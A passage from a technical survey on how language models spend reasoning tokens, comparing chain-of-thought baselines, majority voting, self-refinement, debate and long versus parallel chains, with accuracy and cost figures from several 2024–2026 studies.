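The argument for using more tokens holds under either baseline if the user measures the gain and the extra tokens against the same baseline. It is weak when the requested gain is too small for a test to distinguish from zero. For example, Qwen4-Max's 1.4-point gain on GSM8K was measured on only 100 questions.

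The central claim for selective use also holds. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that chains of thought gained 14.5 points more on symbolic tasks than on language tasks when compared with requested answers, and 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.9 points over requested answers and −1.3 over forced ones, so hidden reasoning in the baseline didn't mask a large benefit there. The individual gains that Sprague and colleagues report for mathematics may be too low for models that reasoned despite being told to answer directly.

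The claim that built-in reasoning has made the prompt redundant is about prompting, so it should be tested against requested answers, where it mostly holds. Preet and colleagues asked for the answer letter alone and found that no prompting technique improved four open-weight reasoning models by more than 0.51 points. On eight models run without reasoning, five techniques gained between 3.9 and 4.7 points, so prompting still has some value there. This doesn't mean that strong models no longer benefit from reasoning. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy with forced answers came with about 1.07 more points of gain from a chain of thought. With requested answers, the figure was 0.03, because the stronger models had already done much of the reasoning.

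### Matching the baseline to the deployment

The right baseline is what the system would do if the user chose not to use reasoning. If it would request a label and read the reply, the user should test that exact request, count every output token, including hidden ones, and report *w*. If the software would cut the reply off after a few tokens or write the start of the answer itself, the forced baseline applies. If the model always reasons, the baseline is its lowest effort setting or a different model.

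Measuring gains against the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chains of thought on models that benefit less from them. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chains of thought for only a third of its models and picks the third that gains most. If the team picked by gains over forced answers but deployed requested answers, each chosen model gained 8.8 points less on GSM8K and 13.1 less on MATH-500 than if it had picked by gains over requested answers. The opposite mistake reduced the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points across the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't yet know how it will deploy can split its trial questions equally between the two baselines, which adds no model calls. In simulated trials of 100 questions, this reduced the larger of the two possible losses on all four benchmarks.

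The choice of baseline matters less to a team that only needs to know whether a chain of thought helps each model by more than some minimum. With cut-offs of 2, 5 and 10 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 3% to 16% of models, because most gained far more than the cut-off. But most of those gains were on mathematics. On a decision task, a gain of one or two points would be close to the 2-point cut-off, and the choice of baseline could change the decision.

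## When a majority vote helps and when it entrenches a mistake

The natural baseline for a majority vote is a single answer sampled with the same prompt. Extra samples don't change which answer the model is most likely to give, but they make the vote more likely to settle on it. The vote therefore beats the baseline when that answer is right, and does worse when it is wrong because it discards the correct answers a single sample would sometimes give.

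### The arithmetic of two options

Suppose a model has to accept or reject an offer, and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. With five samples, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%. It is 25.9% for exactly four and 7.8% for all five, so the vote is right 68% of the time. For an odd number *N* of samples, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

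A majority vote over 15 independent samples is right 79% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

A real workload contains both kinds of question. The last row of the table shows a mix in which the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half.

| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes | Unlimited votes |
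|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% | 0% |
| Half at 90%, half at 40% | 65% | 66% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Three votes slightly improve accuracy on this workload, but 15 votes reduce it, because voting can add at most 10 points on the easy questions and can remove up to 40 on the hard ones. A user who put only the 65% average into the formula would expect 15 votes to reach 89%. Roitman says accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples, which is true of the 60% row but not of the mixture.

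Let *q* be the chance that one sample is right on a question. With unlimited votes, accuracy on that question rises by 1 − *q* if the model's most likely answer is right and falls by *q* if it is wrong. In the mixed workload, the average change is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.15, which takes accuracy from 65% to 50%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, for yes/no votes, the majority's error rate tends to the share of cases on which a single vote is right less than half the time as votes are added.

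A user with a few hundred labelled cases can check whether voting helps or hurts on their own workload. They sample each case 10 or 15 times, then compare the accuracy of the most common answer with the average accuracy of a single sample. If the two figures are close, voting adds little.

### More than two options

With several options, an answer can win without a majority. Suppose a model chooses among four treatments, picking the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. With ties broken at random, the right treatment wins a vote of five samples 51% of the time and a vote of 15 samples 69% of the time.

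Now suppose that the model still picks the right treatment 40% of the time, but picks one particular wrong treatment 50% of the time and the other two 5% each. Adding votes then pushes accuracy towards zero. Whether voting helps therefore depends on both single-sample accuracy and whether the model's wrong answers are spread out or concentrated on one option.

Majority voting is least forgiving of errors in a yes/no decision, because all the wrong samples give the same answer. When a model routes a complaint to one of ten departments, its errors can spread across several wrong answers, though most can still go to one department that sounds right but isn't.

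### Why samples from one model share its mistakes

Every sample for a question comes from the same model with the same probabilities. If the model assigns a high probability to one wrong answer, each new sample is likely to repeat it. Errors are therefore correlated across a set of questions, even when the samples for any one question are independent draws.

A formula from survey statistics turns this correlation into an effective number of votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, applies it to language models. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two votes, then

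$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between votes is 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes counts as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the mixed workload above, the correlation is the variance of the two chances divided by 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.0625 / 0.2275 = 0.27, so 15 votes count as about three.

Even this overstates the vote's accuracy. Three independent votes at 65% would be right 72% of the time, but the 15 correlated votes were right only 61% of the time. The formula describes how steady the vote share is, but doesn't account for the share settling on the wrong side, which happens on half the questions.

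Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether skewed preferences are enough to explain why wrong votes agree. They used some of a model's runs to estimate its preferences among the wrong answers to each question. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared the agreement in the simulation with the agreement in a real run. For five open-weight models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the real agreement.

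For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Many people contributed the GPT-4.1 data using their own prompts, so the shortfall may reflect how the data was collected more than the model.

Two obvious remedies are to vary the prompt and to vary the model. Nitarach tried the first on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight votes per problem from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Some prompts told the model to look for small cases first, others to work backwards, and others to classify the problem before solving it. Three mixtures of these prompts solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. The unmodified system averaged 39.3 over 21 runs and ranged from 34 to 42, so the mixtures made no visible difference.

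Voting across different models can also fail because they often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote across 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall must come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

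### Bahuguna's study of hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on individual questions. Two small models without built-in reasoning each answered all 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-way vote and called any drop a backfire.

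| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest fall on one question, points | 47 | 46 |
| Largest rise on one question, points | 66 | 70 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the losses were smaller than the gains. Accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but it can rise by 55 points on one the model gets right 45% of the time if its errors are scattered across different wrong answers.

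The headline figures make voting look more harmful than it is, because any fall in accuracy counts as a backfire, even a drop from 3% to zero on a question the model would almost certainly have got wrong anyway. By the arithmetic above, voting will backfire on nearly every question whose most common answer is wrong, except those the model never gets right. The backfire rates should therefore be slightly below the vote's error rates, which were about 63% and 69%, and they are. If voting gets 95% of a workload right, it could backfire on only about 5% of it.

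Llama's single-sample accuracy is also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weak evidence about models that know something about the subject. Bahuguna therefore treats Qwen as the main demonstration.

The average gain may be worth the cost. Using 63 extra samples per question to gain 2.7 percentage points works out to about 2,300 samples per avoided error. Qwen's chains averaged about 600 tokens, so at $0.50 per million tokens, each avoided error would cost about 70 cents.

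Bahuguna has revised the paper twice and lists two dozen corrections and disclosures. The most important are these:

- The first version blamed both failed attempts to predict backfires on the models' overconfidence. Bahuguna withdrew that explanation after finding that the attempts failed for different reasons.
- A later comparison of ways to estimate the best number of votes had no surviving results file. Bahuguna reran it with 20 different random seeds, and the three published verdicts held in only 8, 14 and 14 of them, so the paper now marks all three as unsupported.
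- The paper had described random tie-breaking, but the code picked the alphabetically first option. With random ties, Qwen's count of backfires ranges from 109 to 113 questions, against the published 112.

None of these changes the main finding. The paper leaves open whether the finding holds for reasoning models. The three that Bahuguna tried did not answer often enough to compare, because they were unavailable or ran out of output tokens first.

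### Agreement does not show when to vote

If users could tell when voting would backfire, they could take a single sample on those questions and vote on the rest. Bahuguna calculated that a perfect choice of the number of votes for each question would score 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the calculation used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score that choice. Allowing for this, a perfect choice would probably beat a single sample by 10 to 12 points with Qwen and 11 to 14 with Llama.

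Bahuguna tested two gates, which are rules that use a few trial samples to decide whether to hold the full vote. The agreement gate drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them shared it. Otherwise it went on to a 64-way vote. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, a tenth of a point below always voting. It used fewer samples, about 40 and 46 per question on average, so it saved computation without improving accuracy.

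Agreement among samples measures how strongly a model prefers its most common answer, and doesn't directly measure whether that answer is right. On a yes/no question, a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time both split their votes 60/40 on average. Models usually have stronger preferences on questions they know, so agreement and accuracy are related in practice, but the relation was poor on GPQA. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than when its samples disagreed. Bahuguna considers Llama's pattern unexplained.

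The other gate used token entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when its probability is spread evenly over many possible tokens. This gate drew four samples, averaged the entropy over all their tokens, and held the 64-way vote only if the average was high. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, it scored 31.8% with Qwen, the same as one sample or a full vote, and 30.5% with Llama, the same as a full vote. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a chain was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was, not how certain the model was of its answer.

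Bahuguna then looked at the answer token alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model gave its answer with near certainty, typically favoring it over the next option by at least 780 million to one. The reasoning has apparently determined the answer by then, so the model's confidence in the answer token can't identify which of several disagreeing chains to trust.

Larger models can be just as consistent in their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. In 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

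Chain-of-thought prompting made agreement a more reliable sign that an answer was correct. Among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers, 39% were wrong without chain-of-thought and 28% were wrong with it. The participants wrote their own prompts and nobody logged the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and found the same overconfidence.

GPQA is unusually hard, and agreement is more useful where a model is usually right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance examinations and financial reports. They reworded the questions, reordered the options or added irrelevant text, and measured how often the answer stayed the same. This tests the assumption behind majority voting, that a consistent answer is more likely to be correct, though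 with varied prompts instead of repeated samples of one prompt.

About 60% of all errors occurred when the model's answers were highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every version. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict. The counts imply an error rate of about 6% where consistency was high and 34% where it was low. A split vote is therefore a good reason to send a case to a person, though a unanimous answer can still be wrong.

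### Voting with strong models

When a model is strong, a majority vote has few errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, by Chiyan Loo, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 98% with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

If each chain costs *c*, going from one chain to three costs 2*c* more per question and avoids 1.2 errors per hundred questions, so it breaks even when an error costs 2*c* / 0.012, or about 167*c*. Going from three to 15 costs another 12*c* and avoids 0.4 errors per hundred, so it breaks even at 12*c* / 0.004 = 3,000*c*. A 1,000-token chain at $15 per million tokens costs 1.5 cents, so going to three chains is worthwhile if an error costs at least $2.50, and going on to 15 if it costs at least $45.

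Loo reports using 250 questions for the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If Pro answered the same number, its 0.4-point gain is only one question and its 1.2-point gain is three. Loo also had a second model read the chains and choose the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes. This step adds tokens that the calculation leaves out and may add errors.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 10 chains and fell slightly beyond 15, which Loo attributes to noise from the extra chains. If a plain count decided the answer, a persistent decline would point to questions where the most common answer is wrong. But here a model chose the answer, so the decline could equally come from that model or from chance on a question or two.

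*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives a better-measured example, using 1,037 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the admission test for American law schools. A five-way vote raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.1% to 98.0%. The paper treats these gains as negligible and describes the models' errors as resistant to resampling.

GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions. Majority voting corrected 18 of them and left the other ten or so wrong, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The vote took four extra samples per question, or about 230 per corrected answer, which comes to roughly $3.50 at 1.5 cents a sample. Claude Opus 4 gained 13 questions and lost 4, so at the same price each net correction would cost about $7.

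Votes over only three samples have done worse. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared single answers from GPT-4o with majority votes over three answers on WinoGrande, a commonsense test of who or what a pronoun refers to, and on the 448-question version of GPQA. It also tested voting over Reflection, a longer procedure in which one model call criticises an answer and another revises it.

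| GPT-4o | WinoGrande, accuracy | WinoGrande, total cost | GPQA, accuracy | GPQA, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.20% | $1.92 | 43.90% | $2.28 |
| Vote over three answers | 86.98% | $5.71 | 41.39% | $6.75 |
| One run of Reflection | 87.90% | $5.97 | 45.90% | $7.46 |
| Vote over three runs of Reflection | 88.86% | $23.52 | 46.65% | $34.21 |

The plain vote used three times as many tokens as a single answer and got about 3 fewer of 1,267 questions right on WinoGrande and 11 fewer of 448 on GPQA. Yang and colleagues drew the votes at a temperature of 0.7 but the single answers at zero, so part of the loss could come from the noisier samples.

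Voting over Reflection got about 12 more WinoGrande questions right for an extra $17.55, or $1.44 per avoided error. On GPQA it got only three more right, at about $8 each, and a gain that small could be chance. The paper's own method, which reviews several questions together, was cheaper and slightly more accurate than voting over Reflection.

In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about what a film clip implies, while a single run scored 78.5. When Gemini got a question wrong, at least two of the three runs usually contained the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

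### Hard questions and built-in reasoning

The near-perfect scores on MATH-500 and the LSAT don't show whether voting helps when a reasoning model still makes many errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with eight open-weight models, sampling each question eight times. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, ran both with and without built-in reasoning, with nothing else changed.

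Reasoning made the Qwen models' wrong answers more alike, but also less frequent. On GPQA, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched rose from 65% to 77%, which makes it harder for the right answer to win the vote when fewer than half the samples are right. But across the five benchmarks, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

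The next table gives the average gain from using an eight-way vote instead of one sample, for the four models with reasoning and the four without. The break-even price uses Althoubi's average token counts at $15 per million tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain with reasoning, points | Break-even price of error | Gain without reasoning, points | Break-even price of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.1 | $50 | 3.5 | $2.80 |
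| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | $22 | 3.5 | $3.80 |
| AIME | 9.2 | $18 | 4.7 | $6.50 |

Voting gave the reasoning models larger gains than the others on GPQA and AIME, where they still had errors to correct. It was also more expensive for them, because each sample ran to thousands of tokens. Voting would be worth its price in every row if an error cost $100, but only in the rows without reasoning if an error cost $10. Most open-weight models cost far less than $15 per million tokens. At $0.50 per million, all six break-even error costs fall below $2.

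Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples that looked more reliable, judged by length, probabilities or other signals. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

On some hard questions, the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. On Nitarach's olympiad problems, the best eight-vote run solved 42 of 50. In a separate analysis by the competition's hosts, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45 or 46 problems at least once in 20 attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote, although 20 attempts are also more likely than eight to include a right answer.

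Nitarach suggests replacing the vote count with a checker, such as code that tests each candidate answer against the problem's conditions. That would work only for decisions whose conditions a program can test, such as whether a supplier's total is within budget.

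## The same tokens spent differently: one long chain, many votes or self-criticism

A checker is one of many alternatives to counting votes. A user with 4,000 tokens for a decision could sample eight chains of 500 tokens and take the most common answer, or use the same tokens for one long chain or for a draft that the model criticises and rewrites. Papers that propose such methods often compare them with a single short chain, which uses far fewer tokens. A harder test is to compare them with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens.

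### Accuracy plotted against tokens

Voting suits this test because a user can run it with any number of chains. Plotting accuracy against average token count for votes over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chains gives a curve, and a rival method gives one point on the same chart. If the point lies above the curve, the method is more accurate than voting at the same token count, and if it lies below, the user would do better to sample more chains.

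The argument comes from *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which allowed every method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both prompt and output tokens, and used 100 questions from each of five datasets. Voting got 20 chains. Multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, got six agents and three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again, got up to ten attempts.

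For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, voting generally matched or beat these methods, with two exceptions. On HotpotQA, asking for a plan before the solution and then voting did better than voting alone. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, Tree of Thoughts did far better than voting with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. Tree of Thoughts explores several partial solutions and uses a model to judge which to continue.

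Many rival methods rely on the model to spot its own mistakes, which GPT-4 did poorly. On GSM8K it approved 99% of its correct answers but also 84% of its wrong ones. It caught only 6% of its wrong answers on commonsense questions and 3% on HotpotQA. When Wang and colleagues told Reflexion whether each answer was right, it beat voting by a wide margin, so a reliable judge would be worth having. In debate, the agents' answers became more alike with each round, so later rounds added few new answers.

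### Mirzaei's test with small models

A sample of 100 questions can't settle differences of a few points, and that study gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with them, using open-weight Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Besides a single chain, the test covered six methods:

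- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then the solution.
- **Self-Refine:** the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, which takes seven calls.
- **Reflexion:** the model says whether its answer is correct and retries, up to three times, only if it says no.
- **Forced Reflexion:** Mirzaei's own variant, which always makes the three retries.
- **Best-of-N:** the model writes eight solutions and then picks the best one.
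- **Debate:** three copies of the model discuss for two rounds and then vote.

Mirzaei sampled 16 chains per question and estimated voting accuracy at each vote size from random subsets of them, which avoided generating new chains for every size. Mirzaei then compared each method with voting at the same number of output tokens. Self-Refine, for example, averaged 2,627 tokens on MATH-500 with the 7B model and scored 66.7%. At about 536 tokens a chain, that is equivalent to 4.9 chains. Linear interpolation between the accuracies for four and six votes gives 73.0%, so Self-Refine scored 6.3 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens.

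The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method and a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. An asterisk marks a loss that is still reliable after correcting for the number of methods tested in that column. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the 7B model.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
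| One chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

None of the 36 comparisons shows a method reliably beating voting at equal cost, and ten show a reliable loss. All ten losses belong to the three methods in which the model always inspects its own answers, and those methods fell short in all 18 of their comparisons. In five of the six columns, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain, although it used about five to six times the tokens. (Some passages of the paper still give an earlier draft's counts of 28 comparisons and six losses.)

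The evidence is weaker than ten losses suggest. Only two remain after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The design can usually detect only gaps of at least five or six points, so a small benefit from any one method remains possible. Mirzaei also capped each call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off many long MATH-500 solutions before the answer. The cap hurt methods with one final answer more than it hurt voting. On the questions that every method had answered, Plan-and-Solve beat voting by 8.5 points with the 3B model, and Best-of-N beat it by 2.7 with the 7B model. Those questions are shorter and easier than the rest, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

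### Picking the best answer or counting the answers

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because a user can either ask the model to choose among the eight solutions or take a majority vote over the same eight, so only the last step differs. The last column below covers the questions that exactly one method got right, and gives the share where that method was the model's choice.

| | Model picks | Count decides | Model's pick right when only one was |
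|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | 33.3% |

Counting answers beat the model's own pick every time, although the two 7B gaps are small enough to be chance. The model's pick would beat the count only if the last column exceeded 50%, and it was always well below that. The gap narrowed with size mostly because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. It picked a different answer on 24 of the 150 MATH-500 questions, compared with 55 for the smallest model. The smallest model also picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time.

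More thorough forms of judging have done better than a short request to pick a winner. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model reads its own parallel attempts and reasons at length before answering, and this consistently beat majority voting. Over 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each, it recovered many right answers that fewer than half of the attempts had reached. When more than half were right, its success rate stayed above 98%. Reading and reasoning about 16 attempts uses extra tokens, so the two methods were not compared at equal token counts. *ParaThinker* (2025) trains a model to summarise its parallel attempts, and the summary beat a vote by 4.3 points with a 1.5B model and 2.0 with a 7B one. Mirzaei also suspects that training makes a judge worth its tokens.

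### The retry that never happened

In Mirzaei's results, Reflexion looks good for the smallest model only because that model labelled its first answer correct on all 300 questions and never retried. Reflexion therefore amounted to one chain and a brief self-check, which used 323 tokens per GSM8K question and scored 74.0%. With forced retries, it used 1,197 tokens and scored 71.3%. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so how often Reflexion retried depended on both the model and the benchmark.

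This would not have been visible from final accuracy alone. If a system decides whether to recheck its answers, for example before rejecting an insurance claim, its user should log how often it does.

### One long chain or several shorter ones

Splitting a token budget among several chains makes each one shorter and possibly less accurate. Suppose one chain of 4,000 tokens gets a yes/no question right 80% of the time. If chains of 800 tokens are right 75% of the time, a majority vote over five independent ones is right about 90% of the time, so splitting is better. If they are right only 60% of the time, the vote is right about 68% of the time, and the long chain is better. The two options are equally accurate when the short chains are right about 67% of the time. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) develops a theory in which a chain's accuracy depends on its token allowance. If the allowance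 is too small, voting amplifies a wrong majority and extra agents can't help.

Published experiments disagree about whether one long chain beats a vote among several shorter ones, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the token limit for each chain. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) gave five open-weight models three, six or nine steps of up to 4,096 tokens. In the parallel version, the steps were independent chains that voted on the answer. In the sequential version, each step continued from the earlier ones and looked for errors in them. The sequential version won 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the AIME 2025 competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with the sequential version and 30.0% with the parallel one.

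The cap is a likely reason. Competition problems often need more than 4,096 tokens. A chain cut off before it reaches an answer contributes no vote, while a sequential run can continue from where the last step stopped. Averaged over all models and step counts, the sequential advantage was about 19 points on two years of AIME problems but only 4.5 on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions.

The result reversed when models had more room to reason. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent attempts beat successive ones on AIME 2025 and on coding problems when reasoning models could finish each attempt, within a 32,000-token context for the open-weight ones. A model that could see its earlier answers tended to repeat them. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 on both its seventh and eighth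 attempts at a problem whose answer is 735. On the coding problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average when all its earlier solutions were in the prompt. Prompt length was not the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text left accuracy unchanged. But the comparison matched the number of attempts, not tokens, so the sequential runs, with their shorter reasoning, also used fewer tokens.

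Forcing a single chain past its natural end can lower accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, stopped models from ending their reasoning and inserted the word "Wait" instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 normally used 385 tokens on a GSM8K question and scored 82.2%. It scored 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but only 70.3% at about 16,000. A vote with the same 16,000 tokens, enough for about 41 chains of normal length, scored 10.1 points above the normal setting. *ParaThinker* also found that a single chain's accuracy on AIME stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while the accuracy of its parallel paths continued to improve.

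Another way to shorten each chain is to suppress built-in reasoning. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, began the reply of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with an empty reasoning block. The model still wrote a step-by-step solution, so this was closer to ordinary chain-of-thought than to a direct answer. With 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, it scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% with built-in reasoning. At about 3,500 tokens, built-in reasoning did better when the model gave a single answer.

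With a plain vote over many sampled answers, the model did about equally well with full reasoning and with reasoning suppressed. The two modes tied on AMC 2023 at 2,400 tokens per sample, and the suppressed mode led by one problem out of 30 on each of two AIME exams. Weighting votes by the model's confidence helped the suppressed mode more, and it scored 85.0% on AMC against 77.5% for full reasoning. On a set of olympiad problems, parallel answers without reasoning scored 55.8% and a single full reasoning chain scored 54.1%. The parallel answers took about a ninth of the time.

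Voting can't replace steps that have to follow one another, though. On a task that required a long run of simple operations, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared chain of thought in Gemma3 12B with a vote over answers produced without it, using the same number of tokens for each. The vote was only marginally better than a single answer and did not match the chain. A rule that fits all these results is to let a chain reach its natural end before starting a second one, then use any remaining tokens for more chains instead of a longer one.

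Some products already generate several chains for one question. Gu and colleagues, in work done at Google DeepMind, describe the Deep Think mode of Gemini 2.5 as generating several independent lines of reasoning and then giving one solution. Because users see only one answer, they lose the warning that a split vote would give.

### From mathematics to decisions

Most of these experiments use mathematics or code, and many use small models. Voting is still an alternative to self-criticism for decisions, since software can count them as easily as numerical answers, which it could not do with summaries or essays. Mirzaei notes that Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing and may do better there. On a yes/no decision, a critique can only keep the answer or flip it, and GPT-4's failure to catch wrong answers on commonsense questions suggests that few flips would correct a mistake.

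*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on decisions. It took 12 chains per question from four small open-weight models and compared a vote with two forms of debate, each using 12 model outputs. In Mixture-of-Agents, each layer of models receives the previous layer's answers as input. In ReConcile, the models discuss their answers over several rounds.

| Task | Vote | Mixture-of-Agents | ReConcile |
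|---|---|---|---|
| Applying US tax law | 85.9% | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.2% | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| Medical cases | 67.7% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Murder mysteries | 66.7% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Locating objects in a story | 52.0% | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Assigning people to jobs | 67.6% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Logical entailment | 85.4% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| All questions | 69.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| Tokens per question | 15,800 | 31,600 | 33,600 |

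Debate did better here than on Mirzaei's mathematics problems. On the medical cases, Mixture-of-Agents gained 5.6 points for about 15,800 extra tokens per question. At $0.50 per million tokens, that is about 14 cents per avoided error, a small price for avoiding a wrong diagnosis. On locating objects, it lost almost five points, perhaps because the debating models agreed on the same mistake. The vote had only half the tokens, so debate's advantage with equal tokens is unknown, though adding 12 chains to a vote that already has 12 would probably help little. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) held the reasoning tokens equal on questions that combine several facts, and a single agent matched or beat teams of agents.

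Parulekar and colleagues also tested their own method, which merges the steps of all 12 chains into a graph and favours the answer whose steps the most chains support. It scored 69.4% overall at 65,100 tokens, so its accuracy alone would not justify using that many. But in a small user study, people were quicker to find where two answers diverged with the graphs than with vote tallies, which may matter when a person must approve the decision.

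*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also found that longer reasoning does not reliably help on knowledge questions. It can fail to help on judgments too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models pass or fail 200 written proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference verdicts 84% of the time whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof or 10,400. The longer reasoning raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61, enough to pay for four votes per proof at the lower setting. But with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on a different sample, more reasoning effort raised agreement from 72% to 84%.

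### When time or prompt tokens are scarce

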